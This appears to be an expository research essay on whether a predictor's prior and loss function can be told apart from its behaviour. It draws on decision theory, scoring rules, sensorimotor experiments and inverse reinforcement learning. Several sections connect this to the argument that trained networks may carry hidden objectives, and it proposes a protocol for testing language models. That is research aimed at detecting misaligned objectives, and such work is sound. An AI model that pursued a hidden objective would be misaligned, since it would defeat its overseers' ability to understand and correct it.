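| 1/100 | 1/99 | 0.265 | 0.252 |

Any prior that gives both coins some chance could appear in the first column. If weights of zero are allowed, the rule of always answering 0.75 also has more explanations. It suits someone certain that the coin is the heads-heavy one, but also someone who has no idea which coin it is and doesn't mind errors if it is the other one.

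With two coins, the trade is still possible even if the loss may depend only on the report and the next flip, which are both observable, and not on the hidden coin. Let the loss be $0.75-1.5a$ if the next flip is heads and $4a^2-1.5a$ if it is tails. Its average is $3(a-\tfrac14)^2$ over flips of the tails-heavy coin and $(a-\tfrac34)^2$ over flips of the heads-heavy coin. These are exactly the weighted losses in the second row. With three or more possible biases, a loss of this kind can no longer reproduce unequal weights on squared error, so the restriction does narrow the choice a little.

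### Whether choices can reveal a prior at all

Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, where utility is loss with the sign reversed. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if someone's choices among uncertain prospects satisfy certain axioms, the person maximizes expected utility under a unique probability distribution over the states. This result seems to let us infer people's beliefs from their choices.

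Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, traces the uniqueness to a convention, that a given prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, and no choice could refute it. If the probabilities $\pi$ and the utility $u$ fit someone's choices, then so do

$$\hat u(z,s)=\frac{u(z)}{\gamma(s)},\qquad \hat\pi(s)=\frac{\pi(s)\,\gamma(s)}{E(\gamma)}$$

for any bounded positive function $\gamma$ of the state, where $z$ is a prize, $s$ a state, and $E(\gamma)$ the average of $\gamma$ under $\pi$. This is the trade in the coin example, with $\gamma$ in place of $1/c$.

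Robert Aumann put the standard example to Savage in a letter, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of it. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an investigator tries to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive by letting him bet money on the result. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but money would be worth half as much to him without her. He then values a dollar paid if she dies the same as 50 cents paid if she lives. By Savage's convention, his bets imply that he gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving. His choices satisfy all the axioms, so the investigator cannot tell from them that the figure is wrong.

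In other versions of the example, the investigator can at least tell that the method has failed. Suppose Mr. Smith would become more cautious as a widower, so that the utility of a sum $z$ is $z$ if his wife lives and $\sqrt z$ if she dies. He again thinks she is equally likely to live or die. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on some event of probability 1/10 in which she lives (expected utility 10) than on her death (expected utility 5). For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death (expected utility 1.5) than on the other event (expected utility 0.9). This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms. Baccelli also describes a political expert who thinks that a candidate she loathes will win, and who would be too miserable in that event to care about money, so the investigator can't infer her forecast from her bets on the election.

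Herman Rubin concluded that the separation was unnecessary. Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, describes how Rubin's 1987 axioms, which he made as weak as he could in the hope of finding a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour, led back to it anyway. They concern which actions a person would choose from each set on offer. If $U_i$ is the person's utility when state $i$ is known to hold, the overall utility must have the form

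$$U=\sum_i w_iU_i,\qquad w_i=\pi_i\alpha_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the prior probability of state $i$, if there is one, and $\alpha_i$ is the scale of utility in that state. Choices determine the products $w_i$ and leave the factors open. Rubin (2011), in *Prior Bayes*, dates the underlying result to 1947. His motive was an analogy that abramdemski's essay also uses. Going from a known state to an unknown one is formally like going from one person to a group, and nobody knows how to compare two people's scales of utility.

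Karni tried to recover a unique prior from choices alone. In his framework, people choose both bets and actions, and the actions change the chances of the outcomes they bet on, as diet and exercise change the chance of a heart attack. Some bets pay amounts that exactly offset how good or bad each outcome is in itself. Someone holding such a bet is indifferent between the outcomes, so news about their likelihood doesn't change how the person ranks the actions. An observer can identify these bets by this pattern and use them as the common scale that Savage had to assume.

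Baccelli doubts that choices can ever be enough to recover the prior and the loss, and argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. The theorem by Karni and Schmeidler that Baccelli uses as the model of a solution relies on such preferences. This dispute hardly matters for the coin predictor. Its reports don't affect the coin, and when actions can't change the chances, every bet passes Karni's test, so the test can't distinguish between them. We also can't ask a network with two possible outputs what it would prefer in a hypothetical case.

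### Treating costs as priors

In neuroscience, some researchers have used the same freedom to do without costs. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) cite the complete class theorem as support for a close relationship between priors and cost functions. They propose treating an agent's costs as priors whenever its decisions depend on conditions it has to infer. Their example is a simulated car in a valley. The car is too weak to drive straight up to a parking place on one slope, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. A standard controller would learn how valuable each position is. Friston and Ao instead use a cost function, which is low only near the parking place, to shape the car's built-in model of its own motion. In that model, friction varies with position, although the real friction is constant. The controller moves the car so that the model's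 predictions come true, and the car reaches the parking place without learning the value of any position.

The coin example shows how far the theorem supports this. Moving the weight of 3 into the prior changes the prior from 3/4 to 1/2 and leaves both reports unchanged. But the new prior no longer describes what the person expects of the coin. Before any flip, the person in the second row of the table thinks heads has probability 0.625, while the adjusted prior would put it at 0.5. Anyone who used the adjusted prior with a different loss would get the wrong answer. The move also works only for weights on states, since no change of prior turns squared error into absolute error. And because weights can also be moved from the prior into the loss, the theorem gives equal support to treating priors as part of the loss. The car shows that a controller can be built on Friston and Ao's plan, but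 not that a brain or a trained network works that way.

### Losses that share a best report

So far the loss has been squared error with different weights, but its shape can also change. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss on reported probabilities whose expected value is lowest when one reports one's actual probability. It is *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper, so with an even prior, minimizing the expected value of either gives 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails.

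They belong to a large family, the *Bregman losses*. Choose any strictly convex function $\phi$, meaning roughly one whose graph curves upwards throughout, and define

$$L_\phi(y,a)=\phi(y)-\phi(a)-\phi'(a)(y-a),$$

where $y$ is what happens and $a$ is the report. This is the vertical gap at $y$ between the graph of $\phi$ and the straight line that touches the graph at $a$. If $\phi(y)=y^2$, the gap is $(y-a)^2$. If $\phi(y)=y\ln y+(1-y)\ln(1-y)$, it is $-\ln a$ when $y=1$ and $-\ln(1-a)$ when $y=0$, which is log loss.

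The derivative of the expected loss with respect to $a$ is $\phi''(a)(a-m)$, where $m$ is the mean of $y$. Since $\phi''$ is positive, this is zero only at $a=m$, so the best report is $m$ for any such $\phi$.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recounts that Savage proved the converse in 1971. If the mean is always the best report, the loss must be a Bregman loss. Proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events have the same form, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Other targets have their own families of losses. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) gives the family for quantiles, such as the median, alongside the Bregman family for the mean.

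These losses can look very different. Squared error is the only symmetric Bregman loss, but all the asymmetric ones produce the same unbiased forecast. Patton (2019) points out in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that economists generally expect an asymmetric loss to produce a biased forecast. In a statistical example from Clarke and Yao (2023), *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, averaging several models' predictions, weighted by the models' probabilities given the data, is optimal under both squared error and relative entropy (the excess log loss).

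Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, describe a general recipe for such families, known as Osband's principle. Start with a smooth convex loss $\ell(a,y)$, take its slope in the report, multiply the slope by any smooth positive function $w$, and integrate:

$$\ell^\dagger(a,y)=\int_y^a \frac{\partial \ell(t,y)}{\partial t}\,w(t)\,dt.$$

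The new loss has the same best report as the old one for every distribution of $y$. Applied to squared error, the recipe gives the Bregman losses. So even with the prior held fixed, every smooth positive function on the interval from 0 to 1 gives the outsider at least one loss that fits.

That is still an undercount. Savage's converse assumes that the mean is the best report for a wide range of distributions, and the coin predictor displays its behaviour for only two. Consider the loss

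$$L(y,a)=\left(y-a^2-\tfrac{15}{64}\right)^2.$$

This loss is lowest on average when $a^2+\tfrac{15}{64}$ equals the probability of heads. If that probability is 5/8, or 40/64, then $a^2=25/64$ and the best report is 5/8. Likewise, if it is 3/8, the best report is 3/8. At any other probability, the best report differs from the probability. For example, someone who thought heads had probability 0.9 would report about 0.82. We therefore cannot tell from the two reports even whether the loss is a proper scoring rule.

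Step 5 of the argument for hidden objectives is that the predictor's objective may not be the one it was trained on. In the as-if sense this is always true, and it is no cause for concern. If a network trained on squared error reports the right probabilities, it also minimizes log loss, and it would give the same reports after every flip whichever of the two losses we ascribed to it.

### How mistakes reveal the loss

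Strictly proper scoring rules agree about the best report but disagree about how bad the others are. If the true probability is $q$ and the report is $a$, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by

$$\phi(q)-\phi(a)-\phi'(a)(q-a)=\int_a^q \phi''(t)\,(q-t)\,dt.$$

When the report is right, the integral is zero for every $\phi$ because its limits are equal. Otherwise, the penalty depends on $\phi''$ between the report and the truth. For squared error, $\phi''$ is 2 everywhere. For log loss, it is $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

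Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1 and a predictor can report only 0 or 0.4. Under squared error, 0 is the better report, with an excess loss of 0.01 against 0.09 for 0.4. Under log loss, 0.4 is better, because the event might happen and a report of 0 would then have infinite loss. The two rules can also disagree when both reports have finite log loss. If the available reports are 0.01 and 0.3, then 0.01 is better under squared error, but 0.3 is better under log loss, with an excess of about 0.116 against 0.144.

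Forecasters usually make mistakes because their models are too simple, and Patton works out an example. The quantity $Y$ is $X^2$ plus noise, where $X$ is normally distributed, and the forecaster sees $X$ but wrongly assumes that the relationship is a straight line. Patton uses Bregman losses with $\phi(y)=2e^{ky}/k^2$, which approach squared error as $k$ goes to 0. If $X$ has mean 1 and variance 1, these are the best lines:

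| Loss | Best straight-line forecast |
|---|---|
| $k=-0.5$ (errors at low forecasts weigh more) | $0.75+X$ |
| Squared error | $2X$ |
| $k=0.25$ (errors at high forecasts weigh more) | $-3+4X$ |

The slope quadruples from the top row to the bottom. A forecaster who could use $X^2$ would choose it under all three losses, so nobody could tell from the forecasts which loss the forecaster used.

The choice of loss can also change which forecaster ranks higher. Patton proves that all Bregman losses rank two forecasters alike if both use correct models, neither has errors from estimating a model on limited data, and one has all of the other's information. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. In one of his examples, two forecasters make perfect use of different information. One sees a frequent signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1, and the other sees a signal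 that is present 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. The forecaster who sees the rare signal ranks higher under losses with negative $k$, and the other ranks higher when $k$ is large enough. Rankings of real US inflation forecasts also depend on the loss. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff beat a survey of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers, but the rankings switch under Bregman losses that penalize errors in one direction more heavily.

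Recent work has looked for rankings that don't depend on the loss. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) treats a win under every Bregman loss as the ideal, and describes how to check for one using a much smaller set of elementary losses. For probabilities over three or more categories, *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) finds a kind of average for which all suitable losses give the same ranking. With only two categories, the ranking can again depend on the loss.

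Every real network falls short of perfect inference somewhere, so the outsider could in principle learn something about its loss from its mistakes. But the outsider would have to know what else the network could have reported. Someone who didn't know that 0 and 0.4 were the only options would take a report of 0.4 for a belief of 0.4. In Patton's example, a reader can identify the loss from the slope only if they know the true relationship and know that the forecaster was confined to straight lines. Nobody has a comparable description of the functions that a large network could have reached in training.

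An investigator who controls the available reports is in a better position. Lieli and colleagues consider a forecaster with one of Patton's losses who must predict a yes-or-no event by saying 0 or 1, much as a stock analyst says buy, hold or sell. The forecaster should say 1 when the probability of the event is above

$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-k}}-\frac1k.$$

This cutoff is about 0.19 for $k=-5$, 0.58 for $k=1$ and 0.81 for $k=5$, so three forecasters who would all report the same probability give different answers when they have to report a value that could occur. Lieli and colleagues prove that an investigator who can restrict reports in this way and vary the probabilities freely can distinguish any two Bregman losses, unless one is a multiple of the other. The restriction helps because the mean of several possible values often isn't one of them, which forces the forecaster to compromise. The losses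 for a given quantile remain indistinguishable even under these conditions, because there is always a possible value at the quantile and so the restriction forces no mistake.

### Losses that fit every rule

All the losses so far depend on the coin or on the next flip, and they leave some rules without a justification. That ends if the loss may also depend on the observation, which the framework permits if we define the state as the coin together with the first flip. For any rule $\delta$, let

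$$L(\theta,x,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=\delta(x),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule's average risk is zero under every prior, and no rule can do better. Hubinger and colleagues ascribed this objective to a brick. Requiring a smooth loss doesn't help, because $(a-\delta(x))^2$ also gives the rule zero risk. Under a constant loss, which is simpler still, every rule has the same risk and is therefore optimal. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer rewards from behaviour.

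Less blatant losses can also make a bad rule optimal. Ignoring the flip and always reporting 0.5 is inadmissible under squared error. But suppose the prior is even and errors are three times as bad when the flip has pointed to the wrong coin (heads from the tails-heavy one, or tails from the heads-heavy one). The extra weight then exactly cancels the evidence from either result, so 0.5 is the best report. An official who gets most of the blame when misleading evidence leads to an error might even have this loss.

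Lieli and colleagues avoid the trivial cases by assuming that the loss is zero when the report equals the outcome and positive otherwise. A forecaster who is certain of the outcome then has exactly one best report, the truth. This assumption is reasonable for a professional forecaster, but for a network it presupposes that the objective is about accuracy. Someone who suspects a network of having a hidden objective thinks the objective may be about something else.

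### What the reports rule out

With the states fixed and the observation kept out of the loss, the two reports do exclude a good deal. Under squared error with equal weights, they exclude every prior except the even one. They also exclude absolute error on the coin's bias, $L(\theta,a)=|a-\theta|$, whatever the prior. If $w$ is the probability of the heads-heavy coin after the flip, the expected loss of a report between 0.25 and 0.75 is

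$$w(0.75-a)+(1-w)(a-0.25).$$

This is a straight line in $a$ with slope $1-2w$, so the best report is at one end of the range unless $w$ is exactly 1/2, when all reports between 0.25 and 0.75 tie. A report of 0.625 after heads therefore requires even odds at that point, which means a prior of 1/4 for the heads-heavy coin. A report of 0.375 after tails also requires even odds, but that means a prior of 3/4, so no single prior produces both reports. Weighting the coins differently doesn't help, because the weights only shift the prior.

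Lieli and colleagues show that exclusions like this are typical. Among smooth convex losses on a bounded interval, those that give the same best report as a given loss for every distribution form a tiny subset, in a technical sense that corresponds to zero volume. Someone who could see a predictor's best report for every distribution could therefore rule out almost every other loss of this type. Lieli and colleagues note that the remaining losses may still be diverse.

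Whether absolute error can be ruled out also depends on which coins are possible. Suppose the two coins land heads with probability 0.375 and 0.625, and the prior is even. After a head, the second coin is the more likely one, with probability 0.625, so the best report under absolute error is that coin's bias, which is also 0.625. After a tail, the best report is 0.375. Absolute error now fits the two reports exactly, and an outsider who sees only the reports cannot know which pair of coins the predictor was trained on.

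## Experiments that try to separate the loss from the prior

So far the outsider has only read the coin predictor's two reports. An investigator who can change the problem can get more evidence. For example, they can give the predictor a new loss, keep its prior the same, and see whether its reports change.

Two predictors can both report 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails. One has an even prior and minimizes plain squared error. The other has a prior of 3/4 for the heads-heavy coin and gives errors triple weight if the coin is tails-heavy. If the investigator asks both to minimize plain squared error, the even-prior predictor gives the same reports as before. The 3/4-prior predictor no longer gives extra weight to errors on the tails-heavy coin, so its reports rise to 0.70 after heads and 0.50 after tails.

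A piece of paper with the two original reports written on it would also be classified as an even-prior predictor. The investigator should therefore make another request that ought to change the reports of every predictor that can respond at all, such as counting errors three times as heavily if the coin is heads-heavy. The table gives the report after heads, then the report after tails.

| Loss requested | Even-prior predictor | 3/4-prior predictor | Scrap of paper |
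|---|---|---|---|
| None (each keeps its own) | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| Plain squared error | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.700, 0.500 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| Errors triple if heads-heavy | 0.700, 0.500 | 0.732, 0.625 | 0.625, 0.375 |

This test replaces an assumption about the predictor's loss with the assumption that the predictor complies by switching from its old loss to the new one. Someone who privately dreads errors on the tails-heavy coin might agree to the request but keep hedging, which would make their 3/4 prior look even.

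Most of the relevant experiments study people, and psychologists have found ways to learn about someone's loss without asking them to change it.

### Inferring a loss from skewed errors

In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) controlled how skewed people's errors were in an aiming task. They inferred the loss from how people's average aim shifted.

A made-up example shows why skew is useful. Suppose a device pushes one shot in four 10 mm to the right, at random, and leaves the others alone. How far to the left should the shooter aim? If the loss is the size of the error raised to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, the best correction $a$ satisfies

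$$\frac{a}{10-a}=\left(\frac13\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

This gives a correction of 2.5 mm for squared error and 1 mm for an exponent of 1.5. Under absolute error ($\alpha=1$), the shooter should make no correction and accept missing a quarter of the time. If the device pushed shots left and right equally often, aiming straight at the target would be best under all three losses, so the experimenter could not tell which one the shooter had.

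Körding and Wolpert found that people's loss grew roughly with the square of the error for small errors and more slowly for large ones. Rare large misses therefore affected people's aim less than squared error would imply. Fitting the loss as a single power of the error has given exponents between 1 and 2 in some experiments, although others have supported an exponent of 2.

Inferring the loss from a shooter's aim also requires an assumption about the shooter's beliefs. A shooter who uses squared error but thinks the device interferes with only one shot in ten will aim 1 mm to the left, just like a shooter with an exponent of 1.5 who knows the true rate. Experimenters therefore give people a lot of practice and assume that they learn roughly the right distribution.

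Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, tested whether the loss depends on the kind of feedback. Thirty people each made 2,000 reaches towards a target without seeing their hand. The experimenters shifted a cursor representing the hand sideways by a random amount, drawn from a skewed distribution whose mean differed from its mode, the most common value. People who minimize squared error should compensate for the mean shift, while people who try to hit the target as often as possible should compensate for the mode.

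Depending on the trial, people saw the cursor halfway through the reach as a single dot, as a cloud of dots, or not at all. On the trials with no cursor, where the two strategies differ most, people's average compensation was within about 1 mm of the 10 mm that minimizes squared error. One group compensated just as much as the others even though they had another incentive: on the trials with a single dot, they earned two cents, heard a pleasant sound and saw the target double in size whenever the cursor hit it.

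In another experiment, people who learned only whether they had hit the target compensated for the mode. People who also saw the size of their errors went back to compensating for the mean, and kept missing a target they were paid to hit.

The experimenters told participants to "hit the target" and paid them for hits, but squared error still described most people's behaviour better. Instructions and payments can therefore be a poor guide to the loss that fits. The loss also changed with the feedback, so it is hard to treat a person's loss function as a fixed trait that carries over from one task to the next.

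Contrary to earlier work, *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) reanalysed various published datasets and found none that squared error described best. The best cost function was always asymmetric and usually included a cost for the effort of moving. People's priors mostly matched the actual distribution of targets.

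Part of the disagreement arises because fitting can only select the best of the loss functions that researchers tried. The model that Cashaback and colleagues fitted describes the loss with a single number, the exponent. It has no term for effort, and it treats errors to the left and right alike, so it could not have produced an asymmetric loss however participants behaved.

### Varying the quality of the evidence

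Asymmetric losses are easy to confuse with priors. Someone who keeps throwing short of a target might dislike overshooting or believe that targets tend to be close. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) simulated such throwers and tried to recover their priors and costs from their throws. When both were unknown, the estimates of the two rose and fell together, and a range of combinations fit the throws about equally well. Fixing either one at its true value let them estimate the other more accurately.

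In the coin example, the same report can fit different combinations of prior and loss. A report of 0.70 after heads is right for someone with a prior of 3/4 and squared error, and also for someone with an even prior whose loss is the distance from the coin's true chance of heads, raised to the power 1.5. Changing the evidence can help distinguish them. If the coin lands tails instead, the first person reports 0.50 and the second reports 0.30, because the evidence changes their beliefs about the coin but not their losses.

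Straub and colleagues propose using the same idea in experiments by making the target easy to see on some trials and hard to see on others. The prior matters more when the target is hard to see, whereas the cost affects only how people act on their resulting beliefs. In a simulation with 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility, they could estimate both the prior and the cost of effort with good precision. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain, and the effects of the prior and the cost were harder to distinguish.

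The results from real data were less clear. For one person, who had to reproduce forces of a given strength, the inferred prior depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed. For another, who slid a virtual puck towards a target, the researchers could not distinguish between the cost functions at all.

Varying the evidence, however, cannot separate the two predictors at the start of this section. After three heads in a row, the even-prior predictor has odds of 27 to 1 for the heads-heavy coin. The 3/4-prior predictor has odds of 81 to 1, but it gives triple weight to the tails-heavy coin when it chooses a report, so it reports as if its odds were 27 to 1. The two predictors will give the same report after any sequence of flips. Varying the quality of the evidence can separate a prior from the *shape* of a loss if the investigator assumes that errors of the same size are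 equally bad in every state.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar's *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* describes the problem for perception in general, where it is worse. An observer there has a prior, a loss and a belief about how noisy their senses are. Multiplying each of these by its own function of the stimulus leaves the observer's estimates unchanged if the product of the three functions is constant. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by assuming a particular model of the noise, assuming that people adopt the loss used to pay them, or measuring some of the parts in a separate experiment.

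Which constraints are enough is hard to guess, so Acerbi and colleagues work it out before collecting any data. They pick a plausible observer $A$ and ask how well the responses of $A$ would support a rival observer $B$. Over $N$ trials, the expected support for $B$ relative to $A$ is approximately

$$-N\sum_i P_i\,D\big(p_A(r\mid s_i)\,\|\,p_B(r\mid s_i)\big),$$

where $P_i$ is the share of trials with stimulus $s_i$, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the distributions of the two observers' responses $r$, and $D$ is the relative entropy between those distributions. If $D$ is zero for every stimulus, then no number of trials will help.

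For the two coin predictors under their original losses, $D$ is zero. If the investigator instead asks for plain squared error, and each report has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, $D$ is about 0.28 after heads and 0.78 after tails. Ten trials, half of them with heads, would then typically favour the right predictor by about 200 to 1. If the network always gave the same answer to the same input, a single trial would be enough to tell the predictors apart.

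Acerbi and colleagues compared four experimental designs in simulations of people reproducing short time intervals. One design had a 79% chance of recovering the observer's prior more accurately than the other three. In another, the analysis couldn't distinguish sensory noise from motor noise and misestimated both. An experimenter would not have noticed these failures from the quality of the fit, because a wrong combination of model components can reproduce the responses very well.

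### Switching between equivalent pairs

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, asked whether people who behave like ideal Bayesians have internal models of the prior and the cost, or have just found a good policy by trial and error. They used prior–cost metamers, which are different pairs of prior and cost that demand the same policy. (In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same.) They then tested whether people were sensitive to a change from one pair to the other.

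To make such a switch in the coin example, the experimenter could start with an even mixture of coins and plain squared error. Then, without announcing it, the experimenter starts choosing the heads-heavy coin three times in four and at the same moment triples the penalty for errors on the tails-heavy coin. The best reports are 0.625 and 0.375 both before and after the switch, so a learner who found them by trial and error has nothing to correct. But a learner who calculates them from a stored prior and a stored loss has to update both, and may not update them equally fast.

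| What the learner has picked up so far | Report after heads | Report after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| The new prior only | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| The new loss only | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Both changes | 0.625 | 0.375 |

So a learner with two separate internal models may drift away from the best reports and then return to them. The direction of the drift would show which model it had learned first.

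Sohn and Jazayeri applied this approach to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. In one, people reproduced time intervals, and in the other, they had to aim correctly while the display rotated the visible direction of their movements. The results supported the idea that people use internal models of the prior and the cost in the timing task, but not in the rotation task.

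This test is much more informative than a good fit. Before it, the same theory seemed to succeed on both tasks. The rotation task result also gives a direct reason to doubt step 5 of the argument for hidden objectives. People can behave as a prior and a loss function would require, yet show no sign of having either one as a separate part.

A positive result needs a little more care, because the loss people experience can change across a switch even though the best policy stays the same. In the coin example, the average loss under that policy rises by half because errors on the tails-heavy coin now count three times as much. Someone who learns by trial and error might notice the worse results and start experimenting, which would also disturb their reports. In this example, the experimenter can prevent this by dividing the whole new loss by 1.5, which restores the original average without changing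 which reports are best.

Even a learner with an internal prior may not use it as Bayes' theorem requires. Egger and Jazayeri (2018) point out in *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* that in most experiments, a fixed mapping from measurements to estimates would produce ideal behaviour without access to a prior or a cost. They designed a timing task in which simple shortcuts fail. Flashes marked an interval of 600 to 1,000 milliseconds once or twice, and people then had to reproduce it.

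Errors in judging time grow with the length of the interval, so someone who keeps only a running mean and variance cannot combine two measurements optimally. People's behaviour matched the Bayesian model after one measurement. They did better after two, but clearly worse than the model predicted. Their behaviour better fit a simpler model in which a person keeps a single best guess, compares it with the next measurement, and adjusts it by a nonlinear function of the difference.

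The two timing studies are compatible, since people may store something that acts as a prior and a cost but still use a shortcut to combine it with new evidence. For trained networks, the lesson is to test on problems where the shortcut and the full calculation give different answers, because on easy problems the two answers are often the same.

### When the agent's competence is also unknown

Everything so far assumes that the person or network at least approximately minimizes its expected loss. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function (a score for each action in each situation) from its behaviour. It usually assumes, similarly, that the agent acts optimally apart from random slips.

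In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which maps any reward function to a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly and wants to find a planner and a reward function with $p(R)=\pi$.

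Any reward function $R$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$, because $R$ can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. The proof is admittedly trivial, and a quick reply is that nobody would take such an explanation seriously when a simpler one is available.

Their main result is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any planner and reward that explain the policy. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some silly explanations are also barely more complex than the policy, because a short program can build them from it. Here are three for the coin predictor:

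- a planner that ignores its reward and reports 0.625 and 0.375, along with a reward that is always zero;
- a planner that maximizes its reward, along with a reward of 1 for making exactly those reports and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that *minimizes* its reward, along with a reward of −1 for making exactly those reports and 0 for anything else.

These explanations are therefore among the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is likely to be more complex, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

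Another problem is that negating the reward in any explanation and reversing how the planner responds to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only a few symbols longer. The explanation that a predictor tries to be accurate and succeeds is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it tries to be inaccurate and always fails.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended explanation is a single character and all others are very long. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. This limit seems fair, because designing a language to make the right answer short would require the knowledge that the observer is looking for.

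Two explanations exactly fit the slightly undertrained network's reports of 0.62 after heads and 0.38 after tails. One is that it minimizes squared error but is not very good at it. The other is that it has an even prior and perfectly minimizes the error raised to the power 2.05. Most people would choose the first because they know how the engineers trained the network.

#### What more environments can add

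More observations help identify the reward of an agent that is known to be optimal. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that watching an optimal agent in environments with every possible dynamics determines its reward up to a choice of units. This method fails when the planner is unknown, because a predictor with reversed signs would behave identically in every environment.

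In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study *inverse decision theory*, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and infers how the person weighs false positives against false negatives. They prove that this inference is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

The coin example makes this plausible. Suppose someone has an even prior, sees some flips and must say which coin it is. The loss is 1 for wrongly saying "heads-heavy" and $k$ for wrongly saying "tails-heavy", so the person should say "heads-heavy" when the odds for that coin are above $1/k$. With the usual coins, the odds are always a power of three, so an observer can use the person's answers to locate $1/k$ only to within a factor of three. If the coins instead land heads with probability 0.45 and 0.55, each flip changes the odds by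 a factor of only 11/9. The person is then less sure which coin it is after any given number of flips, but the observer can locate $1/k$ to within about 22%.

Laidlaw and Russell also show that uncertain decisions can reveal the exact trade-off for some people who decide suboptimally. But the result assumes these people still choose the best rule from a limited set, which restricts the planner substantially. The observer must also know how likely each answer is to be correct given the evidence. In the coin example, if the prior is unknown, the person's answers determine only the product of $k$ and the prior odds, so a change in the prior can still offset a change in the loss.

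Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that do not follow from any observation. The more successful methods also make such assumptions, and the practical question is whether those assumptions are believable for the system being studied.

### A protocol for a trained predictor

We can't run most of these tests on the coin network as it stands, because its only input is the result of the flip, so we have no way to specify a new loss in the input.

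Retraining is a poor substitute, because a network trained for long enough on a new loss will give the best reports for that loss and the new training data, whatever it contained before. Retraining also cannot reproduce the switch between equivalent pairs. Under two equivalent pairs, every rule has the same average loss up to a constant factor. Training therefore pushes the parameters in the same direction after the switch as before it, and a network that has already reached the minimum stays there, apart from sampling noise. This would be true even if the network contained a separate prior and loss.

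The tests need a model that can take a description of the loss and a record of earlier rounds as input, which many language models can do. For such a model, the studies above suggest the following steps, each with its own assumption.

1. List the pairs of prior and loss that seem plausible, and calculate what each would report under every planned condition. Drop the conditions in which they would all agree. This assumes that the list contains something close to the truth.

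2. Vary the number of flips and keep everything else the same. This can separate priors from differently shaped losses. It assumes that the model keeps the same prior and loss throughout, and that errors of a given size are equally bad for both coins.

3. Ask for reports under several new losses, including one that should move the reports of every candidate. This can separate a prior from a weight on one of the coins. It assumes that the model replaces its old loss with the new one and that the request leaves its beliefs alone. A model might well take a warning about errors on the heads-heavy coin as a hint that the coin is heads-heavy.

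4. Within the record of earlier rounds, switch from one pair to an equivalent one without announcing it, and scale the new loss so that the average stays the same. A temporary drift in the reports would be evidence that the model keeps track of the prior and the loss separately. It assumes that the drift is not just a reaction to something having changed, which the investigator can check by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the names of the coins.

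5. Give the model problems with a stated loss and known best reports, and measure how far it falls short. This is the only step that tests the planner. To use the result when inferring a loss that nobody stated, the investigator has to assume that the model is as good at pursuing an objective of its own as it is at following instructions.

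## Telling an objective in the mechanism from one in the description

Even a perfect record of a predictor's behaviour may not show whether a loss helps produce that behaviour. In a comment on abramdemski's essay, Jessica Taylor points out that a bargain can maximize a weighted sum nobody computed, and she gives Nash bargaining as an example. In the simplest version, two people who would otherwise get nothing agree on the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains.

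Suppose Ann and Bob can choose any gains $u$ for Ann and $v$ for Bob with $u^2+v=12$. Bargaining leads them to the outcome with the largest product $uv$, which is $u=2$ and $v=8$. An observer who sees only this result can describe it as the outcome that maximizes $4u+v$, since no other available outcome reaches 16. On this description, they count Ann's gains four times as heavily as Bob's. Now suppose the options improve to $u^2+v=27$. Bargaining then leads to $u=3$ and $v=18$, and the observer has to change the weight from 4 to 6. If Ann and Bob had been maximizing $4u+v$, they would have chosen $u=2$ and $v=23$.

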